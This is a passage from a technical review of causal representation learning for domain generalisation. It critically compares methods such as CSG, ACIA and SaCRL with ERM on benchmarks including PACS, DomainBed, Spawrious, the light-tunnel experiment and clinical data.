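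Digit position also still affected CSG-ind's predictions. Its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 62.3% when the test digits had random positions, whereas a classifier that used only shape would do equally well in both cases. Part of the drop may have come from failing to recognise digits in unfamiliar positions, since all the methods used a simple network that does not treat a shifted image as the same image.

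The tests on real pictures gave smaller gains. ImageCLEF-DA has 12 classes of photographs from three collections, and Liu and colleagues chose four train-and-test pairs on which earlier methods had not done well. CSG-ind beat ERM by 4.9 points on average, but in the two pairs where its lead was largest, CNBB achieved most of the same gain. On PACS, CSG-ind's average gain over ERM was 2.3 points, mostly from cartoons. CNBB did very badly on three of the four PACS styles, so it isn't a strong rival in general.

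Liu and colleagues conclude that CSG is more powerful on the shifted digits and PACS than on ImageCLEF-DA. They relate this to their theorem, since a pooled training set contains each object in more varied settings. However, CSG's gain over ERM was larger on the photographs of ImageCLEF-DA.

They also trained a version of CSG with a single block of hidden factors, all of which could affect the label. It did worse than CSG in every task, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' comparison. This result is better evidence for splitting the factors than CSG's lead over ERM.

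Unlabelled test images helped greatly with the digits. CSG-DA, which fits a new prior to those images, reached 97.6% on centred digits and 72.0% on randomly placed ones. Standard adaptation methods scored between 40% and 47%, because aligning the features of the two environments made them rely more on position. On photographs and drawings, CSG-DA was at most 1.1 percentage points better than CSG-ind.

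### Successors that do without a decoder

Some later methods keep the causal graph but no longer try to model the whole image. Behnam and Wang (2025) propose one such method, ACIA, in *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*. It is designed for data in which the label causes the image, as when a tumour changes how tissue looks. One network extracts features that may still carry information about the environment. A second network condenses them into features that should be independent of the environment once the label is known, and a classifier uses only these.

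ACIA scored 99.2% on a version of the coloured digits and 99.1% on rotated digits. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, it scored 84.4%, compared with 65.5% for the best of ten rival methods. These are the largest gains on medical images among the methods discussed here, but the report of the experiment has several problems:

- There is no comparison with ERM and no spread between runs.
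- The text gives 87.0% for Camelyon17 and the table gives 84.4%. For a simulated ball-tracking task, the text gives 99.72% and the table 99.98%.
- Two different rivals, DANN and REx, have identical results on Camelyon17 in all four measures, which suggests a copying error.
- Three rivals scored about 40% on the tumour task, worse than guessing if both classes were equally common. They may have had poor settings.

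ACIA's main penalty, as printed, is also weaker than its stated purpose requires, because it averages the features over the labels before comparing environments. In the cats and dogs example, half the pictures in each training environment show grass, so a feature that encodes the ground would incur no penalty. Comparing the environments separately for each label would penalise that feature, because 95% of dogs stand on grass in one environment and 85% in the other. ACIA's code may well compare them this way.

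In *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their division of the image on human vision. Their model extracts colour, texture and shape separately, then weights them by how useful they are for classification. In its causal graph, an unobserved confounder such as the scene affects colour and texture, while shape is comparatively stable. The model keeps colour and texture because they sometimes matter, for example in telling a red apple from a green one.

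Tao and colleagues report that the model consistently outperforms earlier methods on several benchmarks. Such a result would support using prior knowledge about vision more than recovering hidden causes, because the researchers decided in advance which attributes to separate. Their division also differs from the one between s and z, since a fence behind a cow has a shape too, and the cow's markings are part of its texture.

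### SaCRL: choosing the causal structure from the data

In SaCRL (October 2026), Behnam and Wang no longer assume that the label causes the image. For each of the three causal structures described earlier, the method measures how far the features φ(x) violate that structure's independence condition. The violations are V₁ (anti-causal), V₂ (confounded-descendant) and V₃ (confounded-outcome).

The program measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which is zero only if two variables are independent. For V₁, it first uses regression to remove whatever the label can predict, and then measures the dependence between the remainders. For V₂, it does the same with the features instead of the label.

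The training objective is the average loss in the worst half of the environments plus λ times

SoftMin(V) = −(1/β) log Σₖ exp(−βVₖ).

Training reduces all three violations at once, weighting each violation Vₖ by αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ). For violations of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the weights are nearly equal at β = 1 (35%, 34% and 32%), but at β = 50 they are 81%, 18% and 1%. Training starts with a small β and raises it gradually because early estimates of the violations are unreliable. In a test on synthetic data, committing to the structure with the smallest violation from the start lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 79.8%.

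SaCRL found the correct structure in at least 95% of runs on synthetic data with 5,000 samples from three environments. With 500 samples, it found the anti-causal structure in 68% of runs. On five data sets simulated from published causal networks, it found the correct structure in 75% to 95% of runs.

The number of environments also mattered. On one synthetic problem, SaCRL was right in 71.5% of runs with two environments, 89.0% with three and 96.5% with four. Behnam and Wang therefore advise using at least three.

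The coloured-digit experiment had only two training environments, but SaCRL still chose the anti-causal structure in 92% of runs. Its accuracy of 45.2% was the highest of the five methods, though below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two classes. ERM scored 27.2% and IRM 21.3%, and the standard deviations for these three methods were 10 to 13 points. SaCRL relied on colour less than the other methods did but had not learned to classify the digits in the test environment.

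Behnam and Wang say IRM scored low because it uses the wrong condition, but that explanation doesn't fit this data set. The digunit shapes and their relation to the label are the same in both training environments, so features that record only the shape satisfy all three conditions. IRM's condition would also rule out the colour, whose reliability changes from 90% to 80%. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, IRM scored 62.8% with the same two colour frequencies.

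The results on photographs and drawings are more favourable. Behnam and Wang froze an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a small network on top of it. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the choices of test environment.

| Benchmark | ERM | IRM | SaCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 62.2 | 62.2 | 64.3 |
| VLCS | 74.3 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| OfficeHome | 56.5 | 56.1 | 59.6 |

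SaCRL was ahead in all 12 test environments. On PACS, its lead over ERM ranged from 0.8 points for photographs to 2.9 points for sketches. Training takes about 30% longer than with ERM.

Behnam and Wang gave SaCRL an advantage over ERM by choosing λ from four values according to accuracy in the test environment. A real user could not do this, and ERM has no such setting to tune. They report the effect of λ only for synthetic data, where the best value raised accuracy by as much as 5 points. In the two harder synthetic cases, SaCRL beat ERM by 8 to 12 points even with the worst value, so the choice of λ cannot explain the whole gain on synthetic data. Whether it explains the 2.1-point gain on PACS is unknown.

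The structures that SaCRL chose for PACS are hard to interpret causally. It chose the anti-causal structure when the test images were art or sketches, and the confounded-descendant structure when they were photographs or cartoons. Any two of these training sets share two of their three styles, so it would be surprising if replacing the third changed the direction of the relation between picture and label. Behnam and Wang describe the choice only as the closest match, because their statistical test rejected all three conditions for every training set.

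Freezing the network also lowers every method's accuracy. ERM scored 37.6% on sketches here, compared with 79.1% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Behnam and Wang therefore retrained the whole network for one case, testing on photographs with three runs per method. ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and SaCRL 95.0%, so SaCRL's small lead disappeared. They explain that ImageNet also consists of photographs, which leaves little room for improvement. That is plausible, but it makes photographs the least informative style to test, and testing a retrained network on sketches would have shown much more about whether SaCRL's advantage survives.

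### What the visualisations show

Several of these papers include pictures meant to show that a model has separated the object from its context. The clearest come from experiments in which researchers change one hidden factor and decode the result into an image. When Sun and colleagues changed s and kept z fixed, a 0 gradually turned into a 7. Changing z with s fixed turned the digit from red to green, and changing other components of z altered the stroke width. Lu and colleagues' similar pictures, described earlier, also show shape separated from colour.

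These sequences are good evidence about the decoder for the digits shown, but they do not show whether the model infers s correctly from a new image, which classification requires. A decoder might draw a perfect green 7 from the correct latent values while the search at test time finds the wrong ones. Colour is also unusually easy to separate, because it is uniform across the digit and independent of its outline. The ground behind a dog is not uniform and is harder to separate from the animal.

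For the cat and dog images, Sun and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect a chosen output. The maps for LaCIM concentrate on the animals, while those for ERM include more of the background. But each LaCIM map covers only the component of s most strongly correlated with the label, and the label predictor also uses the others. A map can also highlight the animal when the classifier misidentifies it, and LaCIM classified only 63% to 66% of the images correctly.

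Liu and colleagues used LIME, a program that hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes. This is closer to an intervention, and the results indicate that CSG depends more on the object than ERM does. An even more direct test would be to paste each animal onto other backgrounds, as Bersch and colleagues did with ordinary classifiers, and count how often the prediction changes across the whole test set instead of judging from a few images.

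Behnam and Wang compress ACIA's image features into two dimensions and plot them. For Camelyon17, points from different hospitals overlap, which they take as confirmation that the model has reduced the information about the hospital. However, points that overlap in two dimensions can still be separable in the original features. On Behnam and Wang's numerical measure, where zero means that no information about the environment remains once the label is known, ACIA scored 0.28. LECI, a competing method, scored lower, at 0.23, but was 19 points less accurate.

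## Independent tests and stronger baselines

The LaCIM, CSG and iCaRL papers each use their own choice of data sets, networks and settings, so a lead of a few points may come from careful tuning. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a program that compares domain generalisation algorithms using the same data, the same kind of network and the same number of randomly chosen hyperparameter settings for each. They ran nine algorithms on seven data sets, including PACS, VLCS and the coloured digits. Carefully implemented empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched the state of the art on all seven.

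### Three ways to choose hyperparameters

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. DomainBed offers three:

- **Training-environment validation:** pick the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-environment-out:** train without one of the training environments, measure accuracy on it, repeat for each environment and pick the settings with the best average.
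- **Test-domain selection:** pick the settings with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment.

Suppose that in the cats and dogs example the hyperparameters decide whether a classifier follows the context or the shape. The first rule selects the context classifier, which scores 90% against 80% for the shape classifier. The second rule does the same, because the context is the better guide to both photographers' pictures. With only two photographers, leaving one out also means that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has no second photographer to compare with the first. Only test-domain selection chooses the shape classifier, which scores 80% against 10% for the context classifier, but a real user could not apply this rule.

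The coloured digits pose the same problem. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) note in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that most of the gains on this benchmark in DomainBed vanished when models were no longer selected using test images. A method that ignores context therefore needs a selection rule that doesn't reward context. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* reports that selecting models by measures of conditional independence produced better choices than standard validation did.

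Later work has not overturned DomainBed's main finding. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim wrote in 2026 that existing methods still do not consistently improve on ERM under a uniform protocol. One possible reason is that many algorithms make their features invariant across the training environments, but the invariance does not carry over to new ones (Galstyan, 2022, *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*).

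DomainBed appeared before LaCIM, CSG and iCaRL, so its original comparison includes none of them. Lu and colleagues reran LaCIM on VLCS, but they were proposing a competing method. Most of the independent evidence comes from tests of related methods.

### An optical experiment with known causes

Nobody knows the true hidden factors of an ordinary photograph, so accuracy on photographs cannot show directly whether a method has recovered them. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used images whose causes they controlled. Their apparatus is a "light tunnel" in which red, green and blue LEDs shine through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera. The five causes are the brightness of each colour and the angle of each filter. Sensors also record the light intensity at several points, the filter angles and the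 current drawn by the LEDs.

The filters let through light in proportion to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), plus a small amount that leaks through even when they are crossed. Apart from the leak, filters set 60 degrees apart let through a quarter as much light as aligned ones. Turning both filters by the same angle leaves the brightness unchanged, so their individual angles show only in a halo of reflections around the edge of the image. Still, a network trained with the true causes as labels could reliably recover all five from new images, which shows that the images contain enough information to do so.

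Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families:

- **Contrastive causal representation learning** compares environments in which an intervention has changed one cause at a time. It received 60,000 images, 10,000 from each environment.
- **Multiview learning** compares different measurements of the same scene, such as an image and a sensor reading, and looks for the causes they share.
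- **CITRIS** uses sequences in which it is known which cause, if any, an intervention changed at each step.

They drew the values of the causes from models that satisfied each method's assumptions, so only the step from causes to measurements could violate those assumptions. They also repeated every test with a simulator that produced noise-free images and sensor readings from the same causes.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
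|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: mean correlation with the true causes | 1 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Contrastive: errors in the recovered causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: average fit between each cause and its own learned factor (R²) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| CITRIS: largest fit between a cause and a wrong factor (R²) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

The multiview method succeeded once, recovering the three colours by comparing the images with the light-sensor readings. It did so even though different colours can produce similar readings, which violates an assumption of its theory. It failed to recover the filter angles from a seemingly easier comparison, in which the second measurement was almost exactly the angle itself. The sensor encoder learned the angle, but the image encoder did not. Gamella and colleagues suggest that colours are easier because the camera already records them in separate channels.

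The contrastive method seems to fail because of noise. It worked fairly well on the simulated images, and the real ones differ mainly in that the same causes do not always produce the same picture. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, and the filters change the strength of the noise. The theorems for LaCIM, CSG and iCaRL also assume additive noise that is independent of the hidden factors, and real cameras may violate that assumption in the same way.

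The other two methods did about as badly on the simulated data, so noise cannot be the main explanation for their poor results. Gamella and colleagues searched widely over hyperparameters, reproduced earlier experiments on synthetic data and consulted the methods' developers, but could not rule out unsuitable networks or too little data as the cause. They also left out a selection step that CITRIS's developers had used, because it requires knowing the true causes.

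These results apply only partly to LaCIM, CSG and iCaRL, which also use the label. A classifier also does not need to recover every cause separately, as long as it separates the causal factor from the spurious one. But the tunnel is much simpler than a photograph of a dog in a field. Gamella and colleagues stress that a method that fails on the tunnel will probably fail on harder systems, while success would guarantee little.

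### iCaRL's autoencoder on cell data

One independent test did use part of iCaRL, its autoencoder NF-iVAE. *Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning for Disentangling Cellular Heterogeneity* (Aliee, Kapl and colleagues, 2023) applied it to measurements of gene activity in 15,496 human cells from two donors and two laboratory sites. Each site adds its own technical distortions, so the aim was to remove differences between sites while keeping those between donors.

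NF-iVAE scored 0.63 on a scale where 1 means that no site differences remain. The simpler identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) scored 0.71, and the invariant part of Aliee and colleagues' own model, inVAE, scored 0.80. Their accuracies in classifying cells from new donors and sites into 21 types were 51%, 56% and 65%, respectively.

Aliee and colleagues conclude that environmental noise still affects NF-iVAE's hidden numbers, which they say challenges its assumption that p(x | h) is the same in every environment. But if a laboratory distorts the measurements, p(x | h) can be the same in every environment only if h includes the distortion. iCaRL is supposed to remove such factors in its next step, when it selects the causes of the label, and using all of NF-iVAE's hidden numbers skips that step.

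It is fairer to compare NF-iVAE with a version of inVAE that also keeps its spurious part. That version reached 56% on the new cells, so about two thirds of inVAE's lead over NF-iVAE came from discarding the spurious part. iCaRL's flexible prior also did worse than the iVAE's simpler one, which is more worrying than the gap with inVAE. Lu and colleagues found the reverse in their simulation.

### Planted correlations in hospital data

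Zhang and colleagues adapted DomainBed to medical data and compared ERM with seven other methods, including IRM but not LaCIM, CSG or iCaRL. The tasks included predicting deaths among 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States and diagnosing chest X-rays from four collections. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

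On the original X-rays, ERM scored 0.862 for eight diagnoses together when models were selected using the training environments, and no other method did better. For pneumonia alone, ERM scored 0.718 and CORAL, the best alternative, scored 0.756. CORAL aligns the means and covariances of the features across environments. A model trained on the test collection scored 0.841, so CORAL still left much of the loss from moving to a new hospital.

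On the original intensive-care data, ERM did as well in the new region as a model trained there, so the data were not a real test of domain generalisation. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a false clue, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. In one version, it matched the outcome for 100%, 90% and 80% of patients in the three training regions, 50% in a separate validation region and only 10% in the test region. This setup closely resembles the cats and dogs example.

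| How they chose the settings | ERM | IRM | Best method | ERM without the false clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By results in the training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 | 0.400 | 0.879 |
| By results in the validation region | 0.678 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.871 |

Changing the selection rule raised ERM's score by 0.37, while changing the method raised it by at most 0.10. The validation region helps because the clue is right half the time there, so models that follow it are less accurate. A user who has a small labelled sample where the correlation is weaker may gain more by using that sample for selection than by adopting a new training method. Even so, every method scored far below the model that was never given the clue.

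When the clue was right for 60%, 50% and 40% of patients in the training regions, ERM scored 0.865 and the best method scored 0.872 under the first rule. ERM relied little on the clue because it was so weakly predictive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the other methods bring significant gains only when the false correlation is very strong.

They also created a more natural correlation by selectively removing patients. In the resulting Midwest data, 80% of the men and 5% of the women had died, compared with 10% and 50% in the test region. This resembles the shift LaCIM is designed for, with illness severity as the causal factor and sex as the spurious one. When sex was left out of the input and models were selected using the training regions, ERM scored 0.766 and the best method 0.782. Including sex in the input lowered these scores to 0.652 and 0.657. In the pneumonia version, which also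 included sex in the input, none of the seven alternatives beat ERM.

### Spawrious: dogs on the wrong background

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built *Spawrious*, a set of 152,064 photograph-like pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, using the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used a captioning model to remove pictures without a recognisable dog. All breeds are equally common, so a classifier cannot gain by learning which is most frequent.

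The benchmark has two kinds of test, each with three levels of difficulty. In a one-to-one test, each breed has its own usual background. For example, 97% of the bulldogs in one training environment and 87% in the other stand in a desert. The remaining bulldogs stand on a beach, as do all dogs of other breeds that are not on their usual background. All the test bulldogs stand on dirt, which is the Labradors' usual background in training.

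In a many-to-many test, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds during training and the other two share another pair. The test environment swaps the pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent for an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test | ERM | IRM | CORAL | MMD-AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 72.2 | 71.3 | 83.9 | 82.9 |
| One-to-one, medium | 69.9 | 68.2 | 74.0 | 74.1 |
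| One-to-one, hard | 65.7 | 63.8 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 72.5 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 51.4 | 42.4 | 58.1 | 60.3 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 47.0 | 44.5 | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Average | 63.1 | 60.6 | 70.8 | 71.9 |

MMD-AAE beat ERM by 8.8 points on average, so ERM is not always hard to beat. Lynch and colleagues tuned all the methods with DomainBed's procedure, so unequal tuning probably does not explain the gap. However, they set the difficulty levels according to how well ERM performed, which could exaggerate ERM's weakness.

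The causal argument explains these results poorly. In the one-to-one tests, the change from 97% to 87% is exactly the kind of signal IRM needs, yet IRM did slightly worse than ERM. In the many-to-many tests, the link between the pair of breeds and the pair of backgrounds is perfect in both training environments, so comparing those environments cannot show that it is spurious. Matching the features across environments, as CORAL and MMD-AAE do, doesn't exclude this link either, so their lead on these tests must have another cause, perhaps a general bias toward simpler features.

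The many-to-many tests also fall outside CSG's theorem, which requires every combination of object and background to occur in training. A model could pass them only if something else led it to rely on the dog rather than the background. The comparison did not include CSG or the other two central methods.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that specialised methods do best when the spurious signal, such as the colour of a digit, has few dimensions and shifts strongly. The shifts in DomainBed's photographs are subtler and more complex, so they may not meet these conditions.

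Even for colour, more training data can remove much of ERM's disadvantage. In one version of the coloured digits, a classifier trained on grey images scored 82.0% with 500 training examples, IRM 72.0% and ERM 69.0%. With 2,000 examples, the grey classifier scored 93.0%, IRM 91.0% and ERM 90.0%. The grey classifier's 93% means that the labels are cleaner than in the original IRM experiment, so ERM can mostly learn to use shape, as it did in Sun and colleagues' version.

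### Do PACS and VLCS test the causal claim?

Every style in PACS contains all seven classes, so knowing that a picture is a sketch reveals little about what it shows. Testing on sketches mainly introduces an unfamiliar value of the spurious factor, style, rather than reversing a correlation between object and context, which is the case that motivates LaCIM. VLCS similarly tests the classifier on another collection of photographs. Gains on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method has overcome a latent confounder. LaCIM's test with cats and dogs on grass and snow, which changed the proportions of the four combinations, matched its theory more closely.

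*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too. The pattern held for a wide range of models and several kinds of data, including variants of ImageNet and satellite images. Misleading contexts should disrupt this pattern, so some researchers took it as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

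Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the problem lies in the benchmarks. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. The conditions build on Salaudeen's earlier requirement that the spurious correlation reverse or weaken enough in the test environment.

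The cats and dogs example shows how weak is weak enough. Imagine a range of classifiers that follow the context in a fraction t of the pictures where context and shape disagree, and follow the shape in the rest. Their accuracy on the pooled training data is 80 + 10t per cent. If the context agrees with the label in a fraction a of the test pictures, their test accuracy is

80 + (100a − 80)t per cent.

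For the test photographer, a is 0.1, so test accuracy is 80 − 70t and the classifier that did best in training does worst in the test. If a were 0.85, test accuracy would be 80 + 5t, and the classifier that relied most on the context would still do best, even though the context would be less reliable than in training. The ranking reverses only when a falls below 0.8, the reliability of the shape.

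Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues found that most of the leading data sets they examined still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the danger. Many of the positive cases show a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so a classifier that looks for tubes may miss untreated patients. That classifier would still score well on a test set in which most patients already have tubes. According to Stanford HAI, the researchers recommend data sets without accuracy on the line and advise against averaging results across data sets, since an average can hide failures.

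An average over a single test set can hide failures too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each data set. They then searched for subsets of the test images on which models with higher accuracy in training did worse, and checked each subset with models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

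| Test data | All test images | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| VLCS, LabelMe collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| TerraIncognita, one camera-trap site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the selected subset. At the camera-trap site, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the pictures left out were more like the training data, showing centred animals in daylight. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets of the same size.

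The small share for PACS supports the view that its sketches rarely test harmful correlations. The larger shares are harder to interpret because background is not the only possible cause. Hospitals with different labelling rules could produce the same pattern, and separating the causal factor from the spurious one would not fix differences in labelling. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that the proportion of X-rays labelled as normal was nearly the same in the subset as in the full set, but the labelling rules could still differ.

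### Pretrained networks as baselines

Most of these comparisons start from a network pretrained on a large image collection, and the choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. Plain ERM averaged 62.2% accuracy on PACS when Behnam and Wang froze an 18-layer network, and 85.7% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. This 23.5-point difference is about ten times the gain over ERM that either group reported for its own method on PACS.

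TerraIncognita, a benchmark built from Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, is a harder test for pretrained networks because images from the web seldom look like its blurred and infrared shots. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, a leaderboard, lists these average accuracies:

| Method | Pretrained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UniDG with CORAL | ConvNeXt-B | 69.6% |
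| GMDG with SWAD | RegNetY-16GF | 65.0% |
| MIRO with SWAD | RegNetY-16GF | 64.3% |
| CAR-FT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.9% |
| Ensemble of Averages | RegNetY-16GF | 61.1% |
| GMDG | RegNetY-16GF | 60.7% |

The four entries with the same RegNetY network allow a rough comparison of methods. Adding SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps, raised GMDG's accuracy by 4.3 points. Ensemble of Averages, which combines several ordinary networks with averaged weights without penalising differences between environments, did slightly better than GMDG without SWAD. Simple averaging is therefore a strong competitor to learning invariant features. The list has no plain ERM scores for these networks, so readers cannot tell from it how much of each result comes from pretraining alone.

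Pretraining also makes it unclear whether a test environment is new to the model. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, 2024) warns that pretrained weights can leak information about the test data. Training from scratch would avoid this, but PACS and VLCS are too small for it. Yu recommends starting from networks pretrained without labels, which leak less, and testing each model on several environments.

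The leak is probably largest for networks such as CLIP. CLIP's training images almost certainly include many sketches and cartoons, so the sketches in PACS are hardly in an unseen style. Researchers have split DomainBed's images by how well a pretrained network already matched them with their class names. Current methods did extremely well on the well-matched images, sometimes better than a model trained on the test environment, and poorly on the rest. Much of the progress on these benchmarks may therefore come from what the network learned in pretraining.

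The tests with swapped backgrounds and railway tracks showed that large-scale pretraining has not removed the original problem. The problem also affects models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) retrained two such models, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on examples in which a familiar association leads to the wrong answer. It reserved whole types of association for the test, so the models could not succeed by memorising the ones they had seen.

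As the share of such examples in the retraining data rose from 0% to 100%, both models became more accurate on misleading pictures of unseen types but less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models may have relied on shortcuts to do well on the ordinary ones. If so, they lost accuracy for the same reason that the classifier in the cats and dogs example does when it stops using the ground.
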